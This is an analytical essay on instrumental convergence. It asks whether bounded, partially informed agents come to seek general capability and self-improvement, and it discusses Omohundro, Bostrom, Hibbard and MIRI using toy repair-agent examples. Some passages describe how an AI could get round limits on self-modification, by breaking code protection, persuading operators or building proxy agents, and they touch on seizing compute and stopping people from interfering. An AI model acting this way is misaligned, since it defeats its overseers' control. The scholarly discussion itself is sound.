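# Do bounded learning agents come to seek general capability and their own improvement?

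## What the claim says and what it assumes

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. Philosophers and AI researchers often count self-improvement among the shared instrumental goals, since a more capable agent would do better at almost anything. According to a more specific version of the argument, an agent that has limited computing power, sees only part of its situation and does not know which tasks it will meet will tend to acquire general capability and will value speeding up its own improvement. General capability is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including ones new to the agent.

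For example, a program might look after a small firm's computers on a hundred-day contract. One fault comes in each day, and the program has until evening to fix it. Without further study, it would fix 60 percent of the faults. It could instead spend the first ten days studying old fault reports and practicing repairs, fixing nothing, and then fix 75 percent. Working from the start gives 60 expected repairs, while studying first gives 90 × 0.75 = 67.5. On a forty-day contract, working from the start is better, with 24 expected repairs compared with 22.5. The program's objective is the same in both cases, and learning contributes to it only through repairs.

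### Agents, objectives and limits

An agent is a system that selects actions based on what it observes. Its objective is the standard by which some outcomes count as better than others. Here, an agent "wants" something if it selects actions for how well they serve that thing, whether or not it has feelings.

Game theorists call an agent of this kind self-interested. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* that such an agent acts on its own description of the states of the world it likes, and need not wish to harm others or care only about itself. A program devoted entirely to famine relief would be self-interested in this sense.

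A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. The usual reason for treating rational agents as maximizers of expected utility is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) prove it in *Multiagent Systems*. They show that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy six axioms, then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does. One axiom is transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with those preferences would pay for a series of swaps that left it holding what it started with.

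The axioms restrict very little what an agent prefers. An agent that cares only about today's repairs can satisfy all six, and so can one that prefers to stay ignorant. Being rational in this sense therefore does not alone make an agent interested in capability, and the argument needs premises about what the agent wants and its circumstances.

The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. Since the process may never end, modellers usually add up rewards with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

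V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The textbook section *Decision Processes* interprets γ as the probability that the agent continues from one step to the next. Suppose the repair program has no fixed contract, and the firm has a 1 percent chance of replacing it each day. Then γ is 0.99, and studying first gives about 67.8 expected repairs, while working from the start gives 60. If the daily chance of replacement is 5 percent, studying first gives about 9 and working from the start gives 12.

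*Decision Processes* also works through an example in which an agent gives up reward now for a better position later. Each weekend Sam is either healthy or sick, and either parties or relaxes. When sick, Sam gets an immediate reward of 2 for partying and nothing for relaxing. But relaxing gives Sam a 50% chance of being healthy the next weekend, compared with 10% after partying, and rewards are much higher on healthy weekends. With γ at 0.8, relaxing while sick has a long-run value of 23.8, compared with 22.0 for partying, but with γ at 0 Sam would party, because only the immediate reward would count.

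Sam knows whether Sam is sick, but in a partially observable Markov decision process the agent cannot see the state. It receives only observations that depend on the state and are often noisy. The repair program, for example, reads an error message and has to guess the cause. The agent's policy must then choose actions based on whole histories of observations, actions and rewards, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Even when the agent can see the state, there can be too many policies to check one by one. *Decision Processes* counts about 10⁶⁰ policies for a toy robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves.

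No real system searches a space like that exhaustively. A bounded agent has limited computation, memory and time, so it cannot work out the best action for every situation. It will usually have some regret, the gap between how well it does and how well the best possible policy would do. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposes a more attainable standard, the program that performs best on a given computing device in a given task environment. The paper adds that if a learning agent's program is too small for its environment, the best configuration may keep changing, and the agent will have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". In that case, the agent's limits give it a reason to keep changing.

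### What counts as improvement

Capability needs a definition that does not depend on the agent's goal, or the argument becomes circular. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) supplies one based on P(s, b, D, E), the expected performance, from 0 to 1, of an agent in state s with budget b for the job, tasks drawn from distribution D, and external support E such as tools or human help. General capability is high performance when D is broad. An agent can improve on one distribution and get worse on another, so "more capable" does not name a single scale, and the paper recommends recording regressions along with gains.

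Self-improvement is any action by which an agent raises its own later capability. The most ordinary form is learning, which the repair program does in its ten days of study. The program could also obtain more compute, by renting a second server or taking over an idle one. It could change its own code, or build a successor or a helper to do the work. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, mentions this last route as a way around restrictions: a system that cannot alter itself may build "proxy agents" to run the altered computations. The routes carry different risks. An agent has little reason to worry about goal preservation (keeping its present final goals unchanged through later modification) when it studies old fault reports, but much more when it writes its own replacement.

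Self-modification includes more than self-improvement, because a change can make an agent worse. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) sort self-modification along five axes and prove that some changes an agent would make to increase its utility can leave it unable to learn tasks it could have learned before.

Accelerating improvement means spending effort to make later rounds of self-improvement take less time or fewer resources. If the repair program first spent two days finding a better way to study, and this cut its study time from ten days to five, it would have 93 working days and 69.75 expected repairs, a little over two more repairs than before. With only one round of study ahead, the two days are worthwhile only because they save five, but if there were more rounds, the program would save time in each of them. *A Relative-Computability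 Theory of Self-Improving Agents* proposes testing whether one improver is better than another by comparing the agents that each produces from the same starting states and with the same improvement budget. A strong final agent is not enough evidence because it does not show which part of the process got better.

In practice, people have made most of these choices. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, use "metacognitive" for an agent's ability to assess what it can do, decide what and how to learn, and reflect on how the learning went. The self-improving agents they analyzed relied mostly on fixed loops that humans had designed. An agent inside such a loop becomes more capable, but that is weak evidence that it would choose to improve itself.

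### Three claims that are easy to run together

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines. This argument is about ability and doesn't depend on the machine having any motive of its own. Omohundro (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, added a motive. He argued that goal-seeking systems will have "drives" to model and improve themselves, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word "drive" misleading, because nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one serves many people's goals. He wrote of convergent instrumental values instead, and gave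 the thesis the definition that most later authors start from.

In that definition, Bostrom first claims that several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and circumstances. He then infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an intelligent agent tends to notice what would serve its goals.

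Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, pointed out that Bostrom's definition contains an inference from the thesis that certain things would be valuable to have to the thesis that it would be rational to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the definition the same way and calls the two theses Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Thorstad notes that several later authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. Both philosophers think the inference fails as it stands.

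Call the first half the value claim: having more capability would help an agent achieve most final goals. The pursuit claim is that seeking more capability would be rational for most agents once costs, risks and alternatives are counted. (Thorstad's Goal Pursuit is about what agents are likely to do, which is a step further than what it would be rational for them to do.)

The repair program shows that an agent can benefit from more capability and still should not pursue it. On the forty-day contract, the program would do better with a 75 percent success rate than with 60 percent, but reaching 75 percent would take ten days, which is too long for the improvement to be worthwhile. Its goal and intelligence are the same as in the hundred-day case.

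A further claim, the training claim, is that real training methods produce agents that seek more capability. Suppose the developers trained the repair program on single days and scored each day by whether it fixed that day's fault. This training would not reward study. On a hundred-day contract, the program would probably start repairing on the first morning and never stop to study, although studying would serve its objective better. Conversely, a program trained on long contracts might also study on a short one and complete fewer repairs as a result. Whether seeking capability is rational and whether trained systems seek it must therefore be established separately.

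### The premises

The full argument, from the agent's circumstances to the behaviour of trained systems, needs eight premises.

1. The agent has an objective that reaches into the future, so that its later performance counts.
2. It does not know in advance which tasks it will have to perform.
3. Its computation, memory and time are limited.
4. Its observations do not reveal the full state of the environment.
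5. Under these limits, greater general capability raises the agent's expected success.
6. The agent can acquire that capability for less than it returns.
7. Faster improvement now raises the capability it will have later.
8. Real training methods produce agents that fit this description and act accordingly.

Premises 1 to 5 support the value claim. The first gives the agent a use for later capability, which it would not have if γ were 0. Premises 2 to 4 are meant to make the fifth plausible, and in particular to explain why the useful capability should be *general*. A program certain that every fault would be a jammed printer could learn about printers and ignore everything else. Unlimited computation would also remove much of the need for prior skill, since the agent could work out each answer when the task arrived. Omohundro said in a 2007 talk that virtually any AI task is easy without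 computational limits. With partial observation, an agent also needs skill at working out what situation it is in, and that skill may carry over from one task to another.

The fifth premise also depends on what "help" means. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what promoting a goal means. The most natural account is that promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it, and Bostrom's wording suggests this.

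The pursuit claim also needs premise 6, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that step. Improving takes more resources than the time spent learning. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* counts acquisition, search and validation against the improvement budget, so an agent uses resources both to find a change and to check that it works. The limited resources in premise 3 make capability more useful to an agent, but they also leave it with less to use for improvement and make it worse at judging whether a proposed change would help.

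Premise 7 extends the argument from becoming more capable to improving faster. By itself, it supports only the claim that acceleration has value. The agent has good reason to pursue acceleration only if premise 6 also holds for the effort that goes into the improvement process.

The training claim rests on premise 8, which is empirical and has three parts. First, training must produce systems that have objectives. Thorstad notes that many arguments for convergence assume that artificial agents have goals and optimize them, which may not be obvious. Second, the objectives must extend beyond the current task. Third, the systems must either act on the resulting reasons or acquire a habit of seeking capability in some other way. A training process that rewarded acquiring skills or resources for long enough could instil this habit directly, so the training claim could be true even if premise 6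 were false for most agents.

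## The case that most goals give a reason to self-improve

Omohundro makes few assumptions about the agent: it has goals, it can predict some of the consequences of its actions, and it chooses the actions most likely to achieve those goals. The argument is the same whether the agent runs on a neural network, a theorem prover or a genetic algorithm.

### An improvement that keeps paying

Such a system can change its own software or hardware. Finding a better way of making repairs helps on every later day, not just once as a single repair does. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro said that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or speeds up its learning, "is going to have better performance forever". With a discount factor γ, a gain of g at every step from now on is worth g/(1 − γ). Suppose the repair program could raise its success rate from 60 to 75 percent without using any time or resources,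 and the firm had a 1 percent chance of replacing it each day. The improvement would be worth 0.15/0.01 = 15 expected repairs. With a 5 percent chance of replacement, it would be worth only 3. The strength of the motive therefore depends heavily on how long the system is likely to last, and Omohundro had long-lived systems in mind.

Delay also reduces the value of an improvement. If the 15-repair improvement came ten days later, it would be worth about 13.6 repairs. Omohundro (2013) makes the same point about efficiency in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He argues that systems will work rapidly to find efficiency gains because they spend the resources once and benefit for the rest of their lives. This gives an agent a reason to get an available improvement early. If the agent can also get better at learning, it has a reason to speed up its improvement as well. In *The Basic AI Drives*,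 Omohundro lists better learning techniques among the changes a system would welcome.

Mistakes in self-modification also last. A change might stop the system from working, or corrupt its internal description of its goals so that it works against its current goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concludes that a system will study itself carefully before changing anything. It will also want to state its goals explicitly, because goals that are only implicit in complicated code might be lost when that code is rewritten.

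Omohundro expects systems to have this drive to improve themselves only where nothing explicitly counteracts it. In a later article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he explained that drives are economic, meaning that a system doesn't have to obey them but gives something up if it doesn't. His standard example is a robot that values only winning at chess. Nobody programs it to improve itself, but it looks for better algorithms because they win more games.

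Designers can counteract a drive by giving the system further values. Omohundro suggests requiring human approval for any proposed change, and placing a low value on using resources outside a fixed pool. He has much less faith in barriers to self-improvement. If designers hide the system's code, the system may break the protection or persuade an operator to make the change. If they give it a "revulsion" to altering its own code, it can still use proxy agents. Each measure blocks one route to self-improvement but doesn't make self-improvement less attractive.

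Omohundro also thinks self-improvement tends toward greater rationality. A system that already maximizes expected utility would expect to lose by becoming less rational, while a partly rational system would expect to gain by becoming more so. He accepts that full rationality takes too much computation, so real systems will approximate it and concentrate their computing where it matters most. Under his "resource balance principle", a system should shift resources between subsystems until a little more would add equally to expected utility in each. The repair program, for example, should study only until another hour of study would add no more expected repairs than another hour of fixing faults. So self-improvement stops being worthwhile at some point, and for some agents it isn't worthwhile to begin with. In 2011 Omohundro described a progression in which minds with limited computing power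 move from fixed responses to learning, then to deliberation, and only then to self-improvement as their resources grow.

### When more intelligence is not worth having

Bostrom argues that many types of agent should want cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, and better decisions make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He argues that they should want many kinds of information for similar reasons.

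Decision theorists measure the value of information as the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus that of the best decisions made without it. Suppose a fault comes from a bad cable with probability 0.6 and a bad driver with probability 0.4, and a repair program has time to fix only one of them. Without a test, it should replace the cable, which gives 0.6 expected repairs. A test that always identifies the cause would raise this to 1, so the test is worth 0.4 repairs. If a restart would fix the fault whichever the cause, the test would be worth nothing. The value cannot be negative in this model, since the agent can ignore what it learns. But Bostrom points out that the model leaves out agents that care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and situations in which others can see what an agent knows.

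Most of Bostrom's discussion is about exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. Some agents have final goals that involve not knowing certain things, and others gain from ignorance when they bargain or make commitments. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

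Bostrom also disagrees with Omohundro about how much agents gain by removing their irrationalities. If an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for every such weakness, even those nobody is exploiting yet, and fix it if that doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom sees no strong general reason to do this, because an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

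Bostrom is most confident about what he calls a special case, in which an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. He concludes that such an agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. For other agents, he says, which abilities are useful depends on their goals and situation.

Modest goals do not always remove the motive to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain each time. But this motive applies only if the agent has no better use for the resources and can get them without giving up anything relevant, and a bounded agent rarely can. Bostrom also says that even an agent with no rivals might not develop a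 technology, because it discounts the future steeply or fears that the technology would threaten the agent's own stability.

### Agents that model their own limits

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom shows how an agent would calculate that more computing power is worth having. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, tries to do so, and finds that the usual equations for a rational agent give the wrong answer. In those equations, h is the history of actions and observations so far, u(h) is its utility, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o if the agent takes action a after h:

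v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The first line adds the present utility to the discounted value of the best next action. The second averages that action's value over the observations that might follow. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

Hibbard first proves that an agent with enough resources to calculate all this exactly will never choose to modify itself. The proof assumes that the environment affects the agent only through what it observes, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. If a replacement policy did better, then after some observation it would have to be worth more than the original from that point on. This is impossible because the original already chooses the best available combination of action and successor policy at every point. The agent still learns about the world, because updating ρ is part of how it works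 and not an action it selects. The result supports the premise about limited computation, because this agent has nothing to gain from modifying itself when its computation is unlimited.

Real agents have to approximate. In Hibbard's framework, the resources needed to learn a model of the environment grow exponentially with the length of the history, and looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. More computing power makes the approximations more accurate, which brings more utility. Hibbard infers that an agent that models the consequences of its own resource limits will choose actions that increase its computing resources.

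The two equations cannot represent that reasoning. Suppose the repair program considers renting a second server, which would later let it predict faults better and give it more actions to choose from. The equations calculate the whole future using the program's present ρ and its present sets of actions and observations, so they leave out this benefit. The program can't solve this by simulating its better-equipped self, because it lacks the computing power to do in time what that self would do. The equations also can't represent damage to the agent, so they give it no reason to protect itself.

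Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn a model of itself from its own record. For each past step i, up to the present step t, it adds up the discounted utility that followed and rescales the total as if the process had gone on forever:

Vᵢ = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

Hibbard's agent pairs each past action with the value that followed, finds the model that best explains the pairs, and uses it to predict the value of each possible next action. The full version also screens out actions that raise the score by changing what humans value. If the repair program once rented a server and has averaged 0.75 repairs a day since, then with γ at 0.99 it records a value of about 75 for the rental. At the old rate, the value would have been about 60. The program never has to work out how its improved self would reason. Hibbard sees no circularity here, because the agent learns only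 an approximate model of itself.

Chess programs show that such predictions are possible. Hibbard cites work by Ferreira, who found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. One can use this relation to estimate how well an improved program will play before building it.

An agent needs evidence to learn this kind of self-model. If its resources had never varied, it would have no record of more computing power leading to better results, and would have to infer the connection from other systems. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website about AI alignment, similarly argues that an agent will not see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program that achieves more with more resources. The article also describes how a system might come to seek computing power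 without understanding this. Programmers might give it more, it might do better, and training might then reinforce whatever behaviour led to the increase in computing power.

Hibbard also ran simulations in which computing power gave an agent a direct advantage over a rival. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each benefits from predicting the other. Hibbard's programs made these predictions using lookup tables that started at the same length. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the table space and the other never recovered. But the contest became stable when the programs chose at random more often. A player that always chooses at random wins half its games however large the opponent's table, so an agent can defend itself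 in this game without extra computing power.

### The view in its present form

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an online supplement that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped assemble. One of its pages, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, claims that "if AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," because making yourself smarter probably helps you achieve whatever you want.

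The condition in that sentence matters. According to the page, the AIs of its time could not remake themselves at will, because they understood their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no better than people understand their own neurons, but this will probably change. An AI might become able to read and edit its weights, or build a different kind of AI that is easier to understand.

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly discuss agents that already have settled goals and want to keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of odd drives that an AI would have to sort out as it reflected on itself. It would fix whatever it considered a flaw by its standards at the time. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace that curiosity with a colder calculation of what information is worth. On this view, self-improvement changes an agent's motives as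 well as its abilities, and there is little reason to expect the changes to favour people.

A second page, MIRI's *Instrumental Convergence*, says that a superintelligence would want to run on much more powerful computers and improve its own software. It adds that such a system might also want to become larger or smarter as a final goal. If so, the instrumental argument would not be needed to explain why it improves itself, and objections that self-improvement takes too many resources would have less force.

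This argument does not rely on what AI systems say about themselves. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it said it wanted better memory of past conversations and a better grasp of emotion. They put no weight on the answer because language models will also say that they are hungry.

Arguing that an AI "probably will" improve itself because it then "would be better at achieving its goals" ignores the drawbacks of self-improvement. Salib (2026) makes this objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals. An Arbital article gives a more careful version of the argument. It points out that a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but that doesn't show you should buy it, because a $400 ticket would get you there too. The article therefore calls a type of strategy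 convergent only if, for most goals, the best policy an agent can find is of that type. It suggests an arbitrary threshold of 90 percent of the goals that a short program can specify.

This definition compares a strategy with its alternatives, so broad claims are easier to defend than narrow ones. The only alternative to "acquire more resources somehow" is never acquiring any, while the alternatives to "rewrite your own code" include learning, renting servers and asking for help. But the article relies on intuition to judge whether a strategy passes the threshold, and does not count goals. Tarsney has since worked out a formal version of the argument.

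### What could happen and what very likely would

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Omohundro's thesis as one of five case studies. It separates a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with the drives Omohundro describes, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. Armstrong also posted the analysis online as *AI prediction case study 5*.

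They regard the weak claim as nearly certain. Every step Omohundro describes makes the AI better at achieving its original goal, so an AI could take all of them without departing from its programming. But showing that an AI could take these steps is not enough to establish even the pursuit claim.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the strong claim rests on four assumptions Omohundro does not defend. The first is that either AIs will differ in motivation from a large part of humanity, or people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. The claim needs this assumption because, if an AI could have any motivation that a human has, the claim should hold for humans too, and often it doesn't. Many people make no effort to become more rational, and some damage their minds for other pleasures. Omohundro had pointed to the $8.5 billion self-improvement industry as evidence for the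 drive, but Armstrong and colleagues reply that people who don't want to improve must then count as evidence against it.

Some readers of Armstrong's post were not persuaded. One replied that humans face limits that AIs mostly don't, since learning takes up much of a short working life and people discount the future heavily. Another said that an agent should give up some rationality for pleasure if rationality is only a means. Both replies seem right as a defence of the value claim, but they explain the human cases by saying that improvement can require giving up too much. Whether AIs would pursue it then depends on what they would have to give up.

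The second assumption is that an agent gains more than it loses by becoming a maximizer of expected utility. Armstrong and colleagues doubt this for several reasons. A bounded agent can get only part of the benefit. Most people could be exploited in theory but lose little in practice, and the same may be true of an agent. Groups may agree to forgo strict rationality to preserve cohesion. And a maximizer sacrifices everything that its utility function leaves out, so an agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might permanently lose some of them by becoming one. Like the worry about goal preservation, these doubts apply to deep changes and hardly at all to ordinary study.

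The third assumption is that realistic AIs have utility functions similar enough for general predictions to hold. Any sequence of decisions fits some utility function, so calling an agent a maximizer predicts nothing until we know roughly what it maximizes. Armstrong and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable if AI goals are much simpler than human morality. The fourth assumption is that AIs' drives will be so strong that they would sacrifice anything else to their goals. The conclusion that the drives are dangerous depends on this assumption, but an agent could regularly improve itself even if the assumption is false.

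The strong claim about self-improvement also needs two of the premises set out earlier. The first is that the agent gains more from added capability than it gives up to acquire it, and the second is that training produces agents that act accordingly. Omohundro considers systems that last forever, which makes the first premise look easy to satisfy. The second is about machine learning, which his argument deliberately leaves open.

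Armstrong and colleagues also suggest using the thesis more modestly, as a model of a simplified agent, much as supply and demand curves model simplified buyers and sellers. A designer who thinks a particular system will not try to improve itself would then have to say which feature makes it differ from the model.

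## The case that varied tasks and limited resources favour general capability

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to get better at chess, but that alone gives it no reason to learn anything else. An agent will want general capability only if what it learns for one task helps with others, and if learning it is a better use of its resources than preparing for each task separately.

### Subtasks that many tasks share

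A program that repairs many kinds of fault must repeatedly read logs, guess at causes and test its guesses. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) argues that general intelligence can exist because real problems share subtasks like these.

The argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible tasks. For every test that gives a point for each correct sum, for example, there is a conceivable test that takes a point away, and the two cancel out in the average. In practice, people meet far more situations where correct arithmetic helps than where it hurts. If tasks had no subtasks in common, each would need its own algorithm, and nothing would count as general intelligence.

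Instrumental convergence has the same source, according to tailcalled. Many plans include acquiring resources, so a system that is good at carrying out plans will be good at acquiring resources. Algorithms can be convergent too. Multiplying large matrices, for example, is useful for many purposes. This is a loose use of the term, since a program can multiply matrices without having sought the ability.

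Logan Zoellner objected in a comment on the post that intelligence depends on the simplicity of the world, not on shared subgoals. Factoring large integers and winning at Go have no subgoals in common, but an algorithm that tries simple hypotheses first will do better at both than one that tries them at random. In reply, tailcalled pointed out that Go programs exploit patterns that recur across Go positions, that these patterns are useless for factoring, and that people use different algorithms for the two problems. The two problems mostly share a need for computing power.

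Research on machine learning gives Zoellner some support. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that almost all the datasets in the theorems' average are noise, meaning that no program much shorter than the data could produce them. Real datasets compress well. When the researchers fed tables about ad clicks and airline delays into neural networks designed for images, the networks were still biased toward the correct labels over random ones. A single learning method can therefore work on problems that share no steps, provided each has some simple pattern. But the method is more general than the networks it produces. A network that has learned to predict airline delays would have to be trained separately to recognize faces.

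How much an agent saves by learning related tasks together depends on how much they share. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, analyzed a learner that handles every task in two stages. The first stage turns the input into an internal representation, which is the same for all tasks, and the second uses that representation to answer the particular question. If the learner studies n tasks together, the number of examples it needs per task grows as

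a + b/n

instead of a + b, where a depends on the task-specific stage and b on the shared one. The formula leaves out constant factors, but suppose for illustration that a is 10 and b is 1,000. A learner that studied each task alone would need 1,010 examples for each, while one that studied a hundred tasks together would need only 20. After enough tasks, it could learn a new one from about 10 examples.

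Baxter's theorem comes close to supporting the argument because it covers tasks the learner has not met yet. It also gives a reason to value faster improvement, since the shared representation shortens every later round of learning. But the theorem requires that the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones and that one representation suits them all. Baxter expected b to be far larger than a in speech and character recognition, but sharing a representation saves few examples where b is small.

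These arguments do not show that an agent should keep acquiring capability without limit. tailcalled concluded that people *want* AI systems to seek power, because earning money and gathering resources are among the most useful things a system could do. Erik Jenner replied that a given task requires only some level of resources. Going beyond that level, for instance by stopping people from interfering, might make success slightly more likely, but nobody needs the system to do it. tailcalled did not dispute that some kinds of power-seeking should be limited, but thought working out which kinds would be more useful than limiting power-seeking in general.

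### Ten tasks and a budget of ten

A small example with invented numbers, where only the comparisons matter, shows what limited resources add to the argument. An agent will face one of ten equally likely types of task and has 10 units of resources to use on preparation. A special routine takes 3 units to prepare and earns 1 on its own type of task and nothing on the others. A general method takes 8 units and earns 0.6 on any task.

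The agent's 10 units are enough for three routines, which cover three of the ten task types and so earn 0.3 on average. The general method earns 0.6, even though each routine does better on the type it covers. The general method would be the better choice as long as it earned more than 0.3. How much it earns depends on how much the tasks have in common. If they shared nothing, it would earn about nothing, and the agent should choose routines.

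Suppose that the agent can predict its tasks fairly well. One type of task has a probability of 0.8, and the other nine share the remaining 0.2 equally. Routines for the likely task and two others now yield 0.8 + 2 × 0.022, or about 0.84, so the agent should specialize. With these resource requirements, three routines do better than the general method once the probability of the most likely task reaches about 0.49. Generality is therefore favoured when the probability is spread over many tasks, and an agent that is unsure which of two or three tasks it will face has little reason to become general.

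A larger budget also removes the general method's advantage. With the ten types equally likely again and 30 units to spend, the agent can buy all ten routines and earn 1. With smaller budgets, the best plan is often a mixture. With 20 units, the general method plus four routines earn 0.76, while six routines alone earn 0.6. Below 8 units, the agent can't acquire the general method and can have only one or two routines. Scarcity therefore favours general capability only in a middle range, where the agent has enough resources to acquire the general method but not enough to prepare for every type. The premise that the agent has limited resources doesn't include the minimum it needs to acquire the general method.

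Finally, suppose the agent has 10 units but sees its task before it spends them. It spends 3 units on the one routine it needs and earns 1. The general method was valuable only because the agent had to prepare in advance. This version assumes that the agent can acquire a routine in time, and that it either faces a single task or gets a new budget for each one. An agent that could quickly learn whatever routine it needed would already be general in an important sense.

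An agent that can see which task it faces may still choose a compromise action if its capacity to process that information is limited. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) models an agent that always observes which of two equally likely tasks it faces, but loses reward for each unit of information it uses to adapt its action. Each task has a special action that scores 1 on that task and 0 on the other, and a compromise action scores 0.7 on both. Always choosing the right special action requires processing about 0.69 units of information (ln 2, in natural units). If the penalty is 0.01 per unit, the special actions score about 0.99 after the penalty, and the agent uses them. If the penalty is 1 per unit, they score only about 0.31, so the agent always takes the compromise.

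The compromise is general in a weaker sense than the argument requires. Genewein and Braun's constrained agent treats both tasks alike because it lacks the computation to tell them apart, and it performs worse than the unconstrained one. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (2017) likewise finds that agents with limited processing settle on relatively generic policies in path-planning problems. These results show that limited computation favours uniform behaviour, but an agent that behaves uniformly is generally capable only if that behaviour works well across many tasks.

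### Keeping track of what the agent can't see

An agent that doesn't know its task sees only part of its situation, so task uncertainty and partial observation overlap. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent also faces a partially observed problem when it has trained in a limited number of environments and must perform in a new one. Even when it can see the entire current state, it doesn't know which environment it is in, so it doesn't know how its actions will turn out.

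Partial observation also supports general capability by making memory useful. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in a large office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot responded only to what it currently saw, it would do the same thing in all of those corridors. It does much better if it remembers where it has been and keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each place it might be.

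In a small example, a robot moves along four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the robot stays put if there is a wall. At first, the robot gives each ordinary square a probability of one third. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so it now gives the first square a probability of 0.1 and the second and fourth 0.45 each. After another move east without seeing the goal, it gives the fourth square a probability of about 0.74, so it has largely worked out where it is from two identical observations.

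The rule for updating the belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here, b(s) is the old probability of being in state s, T is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and O is the chance of observing o on arrival. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The rule has no term for reward, so the robot should hold the same beliefs about its location whether it is delivering mail or looking for a fire extinguisher. Kaelbling and colleagues can therefore separate the part of the agent that tracks the world from the part that chooses actions. An agent with many possible tasks can build the first part once and use it for all of them, much as Baxter's learner does with its shared representation.

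The sharing has limits, since a belief about one building doesn't help in another, although the method of forming it does. A bounded agent also has no reason to track everything. A robot that only delivers to one room can ignore most of the building, and the repair program can ignore the history of machines that never break. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes this precise by proving that the family of tasks on which an agent must do well determines what memory and predictive structure it needs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) prove related theorems on when capable agents must contain a model of their world.

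### Learned search and stored answers

Developers training a system face a problem similar to that of an agent deciding how to use its own resources. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training may solve it in a similar way. Training can tune a system's response to every situation in advance, or it can produce a system that searches for a good response when the situation arises. They called the second kind of system a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective.

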